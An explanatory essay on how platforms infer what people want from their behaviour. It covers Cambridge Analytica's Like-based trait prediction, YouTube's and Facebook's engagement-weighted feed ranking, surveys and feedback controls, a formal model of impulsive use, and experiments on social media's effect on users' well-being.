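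Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly ordinary. Its analysts used free, widely available software, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) saw no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL, the parent company, advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO considered a likely exaggeration. Some of Cambridge Analytica's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

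### Deletion and penalties

After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firm delete the data, and both certified that they had. Nix signed SCL's certificate in April 2017, around the time employees were still deleting linked databases and backups. Internal messages show that staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. Kogan had also shared data, or models derived from it, with another company and with researchers in Cambridge and Toronto. The ICO found copies that appeared to come from the project in private Gmail accounts.

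Regulators and courts have demanded nearly all the money from Facebook, for letting the data out, and hardly any from the people who used it. The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking an earlier privacy order. It also required Kogan and Nix to delete the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms. If the requirement had covered only the data, they could have deleted people's records and kept what the models had learned from them. In Britain, Facebook paid £500,000, SCL was fined £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO, and Nix was banned for seven years from serving as a company director.

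The Cambridge Analytica case has continued to lead to settlements and court-ordered payments. *Facebook $725M Settlement Payments* (Levine, 2024) tracks the payments from a $725 million settlement with users. In April 2026 a Delaware court approved $190 million to settle shareholders' claims against directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M*, 2026). *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) found that a much larger agreement about harm to children included another $459 million for US states and territories. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion over the case, five times the FTC's penalty (Digital Journal, *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico*, 2026).

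### Privacy, secondary use and votes

The case would matter for privacy even if the profiles were useless for campaigning. People can't keep a trait private by not mentioning it, because a model can learn from those who do mention it and predict it in everyone else. Answers from about 250,000 quiz-takers were enough to assign personality scores to tens of millions of people who hadn't taken the quiz.

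The case is also an example of secondary use. People liked pages to show their friends what they enjoyed. An academic's app collected those Likes, a political firm bought scores based on them, and copies spread to places where nobody could reliably find and delete them. This happened despite inaccurate predictions, because the firm only had to believe the data was valuable or persuade its clients that it was.

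The claim that the profiles swung votes is much weaker. The scores were probably inaccurate, nobody has established how campaigns used them, and the best-known field experiments measured cosmetics sales and game downloads. If matched ads had won over voters at the same rate as they won extra beauty customers, showing them to 30 million people would have gained about 1,600 voters. This is not an estimate of what happened in 2016, because voting differs from buying and campaigns show people many ads. A small effect could still matter in a very close race, but there is no good evidence that Cambridge Analytica had such an effect.

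### Inference from text

Predicting traits from Likes required a large sample of people whose traits were known. A language model can often infer traits without such a sample, because its training text contains much about how people of different ages, jobs and places write. If a user asks a chatbot about taking an early pension and then about exercises after a knee replacement, the model can guess that they are over 50, even though nobody has built an age predictor.

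*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, from January 2025, builds on a language model that predicts people's openness from the text they read. The experiments used the model to sort political ads by the level of openness they would appeal to. Ads that matched a participant's openness kept their persuasive advantage even when participants knew about the targeting. The researchers measured participants' openness with a questionnaire, so the experiments did not test the whole process from reading habits to persuasion.

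Writing the ads has become easier too. Matz and colleagues needed a separate set of ads for each personality type. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, the researchers gave ChatGPT the personality profiles of 297 people and had it write each person ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers.

An assistant's users give it much richer material than Likes do, because they describe their problems and plans in their own words. *Personality prediction from task-oriented and open-domain human–machine dialogues* applies trait prediction to such conversations.

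## YouTube and Facebook: ranking by predicted engagement

The Cambridge researchers used Likes to estimate users' personal traits. Facebook and YouTube mostly try to predict what a user will do next, such as comment on a post or watch a video to the end. They can do this without knowing anyone's personality, and even age and gender matter little once a new user has a record of clicks and views, which builds up quickly.

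### How behavior becomes a feed

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the large platforms build their feeds in much the same way:

1. Candidate generation: a fast, rough filter cuts everything the platform could show down to a few hundred items.
2. Prediction: for each remaining item, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It works from how similar users engaged with similar items.
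3. Scoring: the system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the items with the highest scores at the top.

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

A few adjustments follow, for example to stop one poster from filling the feed.

Two users count as similar if they have engaged with similar items, so the method needs a lot of data. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. But people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts most platforms recommend, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. They also pay more attention to posts at the top, so the system has to separate the effect of a post's position from the user's preferences.

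The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that companies want weights that keep users coming back for years but have no agreed way to find them. Testing even a few sets of weights properly takes large, long experiments. The weights are therefore partly a guess about which actions show that a person got something they wanted.

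### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

YouTube initially treated clicks as a sign of what viewers wanted. Viewers click before seeing the video, so a click shows only that the title and thumbnail looked promising. The site's search results and suggested videos favored whatever attracted views, and uploaders responded with thumbnails that had little to do with their videos. In a 2012 blog post, YouTube admitted that it had been rewarding such thumbnails, and gave those showing cleavage as an example.

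In March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos to increase watch time, including the time viewers went on to spend on other videos. It extended the change to search later that year. YouTube told creators that shortening videos to get more people to finish them would not help, and that padding them might not either. Viewers clicked less and watched more. Cunningham and colleagues report that the switch also increased retention, meaning how many users keep coming back.

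YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they find. Watching is a more plausible sign of satisfaction than clicking, since a viewer who feels cheated can leave. But YouTube also had business reasons to want more watching. The post compares its 4 billion hours a month with the several hours a day that households spend on television, and mentions the extra revenue for creators. The rise in watch time couldn't show that viewers were happier, because YouTube had set out to increase watch time.

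### How the system predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that YouTube later built around this target. The first of the system's two neural networks narrows millions of videos to a few hundred. It turns a user's recent watches and searches into a list of numbers, does the same for every video, and picks the videos whose numbers best fit the user's.

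The engineers trained this network on what people watched rather than on YouTube's thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because there were far more watches, especially for obscure videos that hardly anyone rates. Covington and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, they rarely learn whether a user was satisfied.

YouTube's engineers also found that accurate predictions can make bad recommendations. If someone has just searched for Taylor Swift, the videos they are most likely to watch next are the ones on the results page. A network given that search as input will predict those videos, but a homepage that repeats the user's last search is nearly useless. To prevent this, the engineers had to leave some information out of the network's input, such as the order of events.

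The second network ranks the few hundred candidates by how long it predicts the user will watch each one. It uses a modified form of logistic regression, the method that turned Likes into probabilities. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of times a thumbnail was clicked divided by the number of times it was shown but not clicked. YouTube's version weights each click by how long the user watched, and counts each showing without a click once.

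Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and 5 people click and watch for 50 minutes in total. The learned odds are 50 ÷ 95, or 0.53. The true average is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.50 minutes per impression. In general, with N impressions, k clicks and T minutes watched:

odds = T ÷ (N − k) = (T ÷ N) ÷ (1 − k ÷ N)

The first bracket is the true watch time per impression. The second is close to 1 when few people click, so the odds are then close to the watch time per impression. The system can therefore rank videos by their odds. The table compares this video with two others.

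| Video, shown 100 times | Clicks | Minutes watched | True minutes per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 25 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Plain thumbnail, long watches | 5 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Catchy thumbnail, short watches | 20 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The new method ranks the misleading video last, whereas ranking by clicks would put it first. It still wrongly ranks the third video above the second, even though people spend less time on the third. Such errors only matter when click rates are high. A more basic limitation is that the method counts ten minutes of viewing the same whether the viewer enjoyed them or spent them waiting for something the title had promised.

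### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

Facebook began with a simpler formula, which around 2010 ranked posts in its feed by how close the user was to the poster, the type of post and its age. Engineers set the formula's values by hand, but machine learning soon replaced it. In January 2018 the company announced another change. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described it in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) as making the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone.

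The new target was a score for "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan reconstructs it from company statements and leaked documents as a weighted sum of predicted interactions, which Facebook then adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. If people preferred posts from friends, a good model would predict more engagement with them even without this adjustment. Narayanan takes the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to favor friends and family, even if that reduced engagement somewhat, in the hope of satisfying people in the long run.

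The weights became public in 2021 through documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A reshare had 30 times the weight of a like. Facebook cut this to 1.5 times in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The table shows how much one weight can matter, using invented probabilities for two posts and leaving out comments and closeness.

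| Post | P(like) | P(reshare) | Score if a reshare counts 30 | Score if it counts 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Article attacking a politician | 5% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.08 |

With the first weight, the article ranks well above the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. With the second, the photo ranks higher, although the user's predicted behavior is the same.

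Comments kept a high weight after the 2020 change. Narayanan suspects that this helped posts that start arguments, since arguments reliably draw comments, but the leaked documents don't show whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

### Five points for an angry face

The best-known weight applied to emoji reactions. Nieman Lab (2021), reporting on a Washington Post investigation, explains that Facebook counted reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" as five likes each. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji shows a stronger feeling than clicking "like" because it takes more effort. An employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately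 likely to include misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

Demoting individual posts didn't always help. Facebook could halve a post's score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. Eventually the company set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

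Some critics thought the press coverage was unfair. The Cato Institute pointed out that all the emoji had the same weight and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the formula promoted posts that drew "love" far more than posts that drew "angry". In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on harmful content explained that outsiders easily misread the leaks. Much of the material consists of posts by staff, so readers can mistake one employee's worry for a company finding.

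Cato is right that Facebook did not single out anger for a reward. But a post that made most of its readers angry still got the fivefold boost, even if people loved many other posts. The best evidence is that Facebook apparently lost no activity when it removed the weight on angry reactions, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an internal debate. Facebook had been treating anger as a sign that people wanted more.

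Users noticed little effect from the 2018 change as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

### Adding surveys to the ranking

By then both companies knew that engagement was not enough on its own. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like them. An obvious remedy is to ask people about particular posts and treat their answers as stated preferences.

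YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that the company was tracking quality watch time while still working out what "quality" meant. Since few viewers rate any given video, YouTube trained a model on the ratings it had to predict how everyone else would respond. A ranking system can then include the predicted rating in its weighted sum, along with predicted clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

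These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 31% for the best predictions of personality from Likes. Weak predictions can still be useful when applied to millions of posts. In a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them worth their time.

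The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Most people give a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once used a scale from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" According to former employees, Facebook chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can therefore pick a survey question to support a decision it already wants to make, though most users might approve of that decision.

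Facebook used survey answers to train a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. Narayanan recounts that the first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one.

### Buttons and defaults

Platforms can also learn what people want by giving them controls, such as a "not interested" button or a setting that hides a topic. But at most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of people used any control other than "follow."

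People who leave a setting unchanged are not necessarily content with it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. A system that treats settings as revealed preferences would estimate that almost nobody wants to hide the counts in the first case, and that a third of users do in the second.

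Clicks on negative buttons are rare but informative. Facebook users gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. When the company used clicks on a small "x" on each post to help predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of posts as worth their time rose 3.3%, and the amount of viral inflammatory content fell 8% to 10%.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's controls

In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's buttons do what people expect. Its study, *Does this button work?*, used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned volunteers to groups. The button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals to the site for four of the groups and sent nothing for the control group.

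Research assistants then compared the videos people had rejected with those YouTube recommended later, and labeled about 40,000 pairs as too similar or not. The table shows how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
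| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The research assistants rated pairs that a model had flagged as likely to be similar, so these relative reductions don't show how common the problem is. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that across all pairs in the control group, 2.3% of recommendations were too similar to the rejected video. For someone who sees 100 recommendations a day, that is two or three unwanted ones per rejected video. If the 43% reduction applied to all of them, the most effective button would still leave more than one a day.

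The test slightly underrates "Don't recommend channel", which isn't meant to block similar videos from other channels. It did better at blocking the rejected channel itself, whose share of all recommendations fell from about 0.4% to about 0.1%. Mozilla could not rule out that some of the remaining cases involved people who had gone back to the channel on their own.

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable concern when someone rejects one political video, but a poor reason to keep showing war footage to someone who has asked not to see it. YouTube was in effect deciding how much a user's request should count, and users had no way of knowing this. DataEthics reported that 39.3% of people in Mozilla's survey felt the controls made no difference at all.

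Mozilla noticed that the two better signals look like instructions, while "dislike" and "not interested" look like opinions. YouTube doesn't publish how it uses any of them. Dislikes may work less well because YouTube treats each one as one more piece of evidence, which a long history of watching similar videos can easily outweigh.

The extension also let people give feedback with one click instead of at least two. People who saw the new button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and people who didn't see it sent 37. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla left out the heaviest users of feedback, which reduced the figures to 50 and 23. Mozilla's volunteers probably care more about controls than most people do, but even they gave much less feedback when it took more than one click.

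### Whether other signals pay off

Engagement-based ranking keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by 70% in the chronological Facebook feed. But the usual feed also filtered posts for quality, so the experiment compared chronological order with a mixture of engagement and other signals.

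Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding such signals can increase retention further. The evidence depends heavily on how long a test runs:

- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. After a month they were slightly more active than other users, and after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

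Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would have favored lower quality. So some of the junk in people's feeds may have been there because companies measured too early, not because it was profitable.

Another promising signal is approval from people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. Cunningham and colleagues are most hopeful about surveys on individual items and better measures of quality, though most of the evidence that surveys improve retention is private. Several of them work for platforms, which know the systems well but also have an interest in finding that quality is profitable.

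Retention is still a measure of behavior, and people may return every day out of habit. In experiments, ranking changes typically shift broader measures, such as well-being or political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too small for most tests to detect. Feeds may still affect these outcomes, because an experiment on individual users can miss changes that affect everyone, including changes in what publishers choose to produce.

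### Feeds that take instructions

According to YouTube's current help page, its recommendation system aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, told PPC Land that no signal has a fixed weight. Time spent may count for more on a television, while likes and dislikes may count for more on a phone, where they are easier to give. Surveys showed that viewers were tired of seeing the same recommendations, so his team tried hard limits on repeats. Search Engine Journal quotes Beaupré as saying that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

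By 2026 some feeds also accepted instructions in plain language, which could be more precise than buttons. A dislike doesn't show whether a viewer is tired of the topic, the presenter or the gory pictures, whereas "keep the news from Ukraine but leave out the combat footage" is clear. Some participants at the workshop had expected language models to make this possible, but they also foresaw two obstacles. People who rarely press a button may not write whole sentences, and the model needs to know enough about each video to follow the request.

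Other data about a user can also outweigh a written request. Suppose a user asks for fewer celebrity videos and then clicks on the next three. The user may have changed their mind, or the clicks may be the habit they wanted help with. A feed that ranks by predicted watch time will tend to go back to showing celebrity videos, unless its designers have given the request more weight than the clicks.

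## Does engagement show what people want? A model and three tests

A user who asks for fewer celebrity videos and then clicks on the next three has given the platform conflicting evidence about what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem would remain even if a platform only wanted to make its users happy, and not to earn more from ads by getting them to watch more. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips when a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

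### A platform that wants its users to be happy

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one item at a time. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
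- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which makes the user go straight on to the next one.

The impulsive self acts first. If an item appeals to it, the user takes the next item without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it allows for the time it expects to lose to impulse.

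A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. Since it loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second part, the reflective self has had enough but the user stays for as long as the items keep appealing to impulse. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. Each one costs the user W, because the time is lost and the reflective self gets nothing for it. Adding the two parts gives:

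expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 1.5. The table starts with content that has no impulsive appeal and then changes one thing at a time.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Some impulsive appeal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
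| Strong impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| The most the user will put up with | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| No impulsive appeal, but longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

The third and fifth rows have the same session length, but the platform has made its users much worse off in one case and better off in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart and would count both as successes.

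If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p passes 5/6, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement is highest exactly where the user gets nothing out of visiting. This would explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Their departure would puzzle the platform, because every earlier experiment had shown an improvement.

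The noisy-choice formula from the first section would not solve this problem. It treats mistakes as random, so a long run of views still counts as strong evidence that the user likes the videos. In this model, the mistakes all go in the same direction, toward watching one more item.

### When engagement is a good guide

Gripping videos are often more enjoyable too, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad for the user. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.5p, with W and q as before. Utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 11. After that it falls, reaching 0 between 19 and 20 items. A platform that stopped at 11 items would benefit its users, but it couldn't identify that stopping point from session lengths alone.

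Engagement can also mislead when the user isn't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to sit through many videos when a single short one would have been enough. The model represents this with a higher q and a lower v. With v = 1.1 and q = 0.95, the user watches 20 items and gets a utility of 2, compared with 10 items and a utility of 5 at the starting values.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content available, it must either have more impulsive appeal or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. In the model, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if nothing on the platform is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable.

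*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a different problem, in which people never get to try items they would love. Its users have no impulsive self. On each visit, the platform suggests two items, and the user takes the better one or neither. Popular items have a typical value of 1 for everyone. A few people love niche items, while everyone else dislikes them. If these fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always suggesting two popular items, so the fans never find out that they love niche ones.

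Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that begins by suggesting one item of each kind and drops the niche items if the user doesn't take to them. For a platform that values future visits almost as much as the current one, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%. The drop in engagement is so small because users already take one of the popular items on about 84% of visits. A fan who finds an item they love can't raise that figure much, because a visit counts once whether the user loves the item or mildly likes it.

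However, the 53% depends on the generous assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them values the niche items. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, compared with 1 for a popular item. Few people feel that strongly about an obscure channel. The more believable finding is that a platform can lose a lot of utility while its engagement figures look almost perfect.

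### How a platform could find out

The remedies that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest all involve data other than session length. One is to ask people how satisfied they were with a session and compare the answers with how long it lasted. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. The platforms in the previous section use surveys to predict how much a user will like each post, which takes many answers. For this comparison, a platform would need only enough answers to learn which kinds of content it can trust engagement for, and could then rely on its plentiful behavioral data for those kinds.

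A platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, they would say 10 items, and the platform would know that the other 4 were unwanted. But it shouldn't aim only to minimize unwanted use, because someone who never visits has none either.

The number of visitors is also informative, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people visit, the platform should worry. An early version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points to a similar idea, a "System 2 recommender" that evaluates recommendations by when users come back.

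Finally, platforms can learn from their own design changes. If many users leave as soon as a reminder suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. To draw these conclusions, a platform needs a theory of how each change affects its users.

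The model assumes that every item in a session comes from the same mix, whatever the user has watched before. It also assumes that users don't form habits or change in other ways, and that they correctly estimate how much they will gain from a visit, which is why they quit at the right moment. A user who underestimates how long they will stay could keep visiting at a loss. Finally, the model treats only the reflective self's preferences as real. Several groups of researchers have tested how people actually behave.

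### Paying people to use social media less

If impulse accounts for part of people's social media use, they should want help cutting down and should use less when they get it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

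For three weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others did, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. Some of their earlier use had evidently been habit.

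A second randomization determined which participants could set daily time limits for particular apps. Limits took effect the following day, and most participants couldn't override them immediately, so people had to set limits before the temptation arose. Nobody was paid to set one. Participants who had the feature used the apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict themselves unless they expected to do something they didn't want to do.

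The 22-minute figure underestimates the long-run effect, because using an app less today weakens the habit tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues accounted for this with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how use responds to its cost. In the earlier example, the unwanted share was 4 of the 14 items per session, or 29%. The two percentages are close only by chance, but the estimate shows that the example isn't extreme.

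People also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Time spent is therefore a reasonable guide to what many people want, but a platform can't identify those people from time spent alone.

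Allcott and colleagues report that 89% of the participants who could set limits did so, and that 78% still had limits that affected their use in the final weeks. By contrast, on most of the platforms in the previous section, no more than a few percent of users used any control other than "follow". The gap is probably mainly because the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal amount of use, whereas most apps bury such tools in a menu. People who volunteer for a study of screen time may also be unusually keen to cut down. The researchers adjusted for age and other demographic differences, which made the estimated effect larger, but this adjustment can't fully correct for motivation.

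The experiment also casts doubt on two parts of the model. Participants repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 4%, even right after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. They also failed to plan around their habits. They correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect, but those who learned about it three weeks in advance barely cut down beforehand, although this would have made the bonus easier to earn. The reflective self is apparently less farsighted than in the model. If people return partly out of habit, their return visits are weaker evidence of satisfaction than a "System 2 recommender" would need.

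### What happened to people's well-being

The participants who were paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on an index of well-being. An SD measures how much people's scores usually vary, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 SD as a small difference and 0.5 SD as a medium one. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, and the researchers found no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. If the unwanted time did people a lot of harm, cutting it should have made them noticeably happier.

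Giving up a platform altogether has had similar effects. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD, and a 2025 study in which an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 SD. These periods are short, and the first experiment took place before short videos became so popular. The participants' average age was 34, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers. Still, they give little reason to think that social media makes the typical adult miserable.

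People can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users a total of roughly $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users. In the model's terms, most users would be somewhere between p = 0 and the point where they quit.

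Such estimates are usually based on how much money a person would need to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. This assumes that a person who leaves is no worse off than if the platform had never existed.

### Platforms that users would pay to turn off

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The questions involved real money. For example, a student might name the lowest payment they would accept for turning off Instagram. The researchers then drew an amount at random and offered it only if it was at least as high as the student's figure, so a student who exaggerated could miss a payment they would have accepted.

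They put the question in three ways. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a brief about the experiment, gives the average answers of people who used each platform:

| Who turns the platform off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| This student, while others at the university are asked to do the same | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
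| This student and every other participant at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of a platform's value, and it makes both platforms look very popular. The third row shows that the average user would pay to get rid of them. Students who did not use the platforms were even more willing to pay.

The students' choices make sense if being left out is worse than using TikTok. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's well-being is 0 in a world without TikTok, −10 if she uses it along with everyone else, and −30 if everyone else uses it and she doesn't. She would use TikTok and would need a payment of 20 to stop, but she would also pay up to 10 for it to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked people why they kept using a platform they wished to see turned off, the most common main reason was fear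 of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

This problem differs from the one in the potato chip model because the student has no trouble controlling herself. Her impulsive and reflective selves may both want to open the app. A break reminder wouldn't help her, and if asked in a survey whether she was glad she had used TikTok that evening, she could honestly say yes. Engagement would correctly show that she prefers using TikTok to being the only one who doesn't, but it wouldn't show that TikTok makes her better off.

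The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's presence at their university, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The average Instagram user would still pay a little to be rid of it, even though most would not. In plain survey questions, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would rather live in a world without their platform. Compared with the choices that had money at stake, the survey therefore showed less opposition to TikTok and more to Instagram. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without the app Maps, so they weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology.

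College students also spend an unusual amount of their time among people of the same age who use the same apps. And losing TikTok at one university for four weeks is somewhat different from living in a world without it. A student might pay for the four weeks without it while expecting everyone to move to Instagram.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

The experiments so far concern whole platforms. Engagement can also be tested on whether it picks out the right posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the feed of Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

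The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. It covered the page meanwhile so they wouldn't see the tweets beforehand. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They showed both sets in a single random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

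People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may show only that its owner follows angry people. Comparing the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed of accounts the same person follows largely controls for this. The table shows how the two differ.

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
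| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm picked angrier and more hostile tweets, and users liked its political picks less than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So people seem to have given more attention to political tweets that they said they wanted less.

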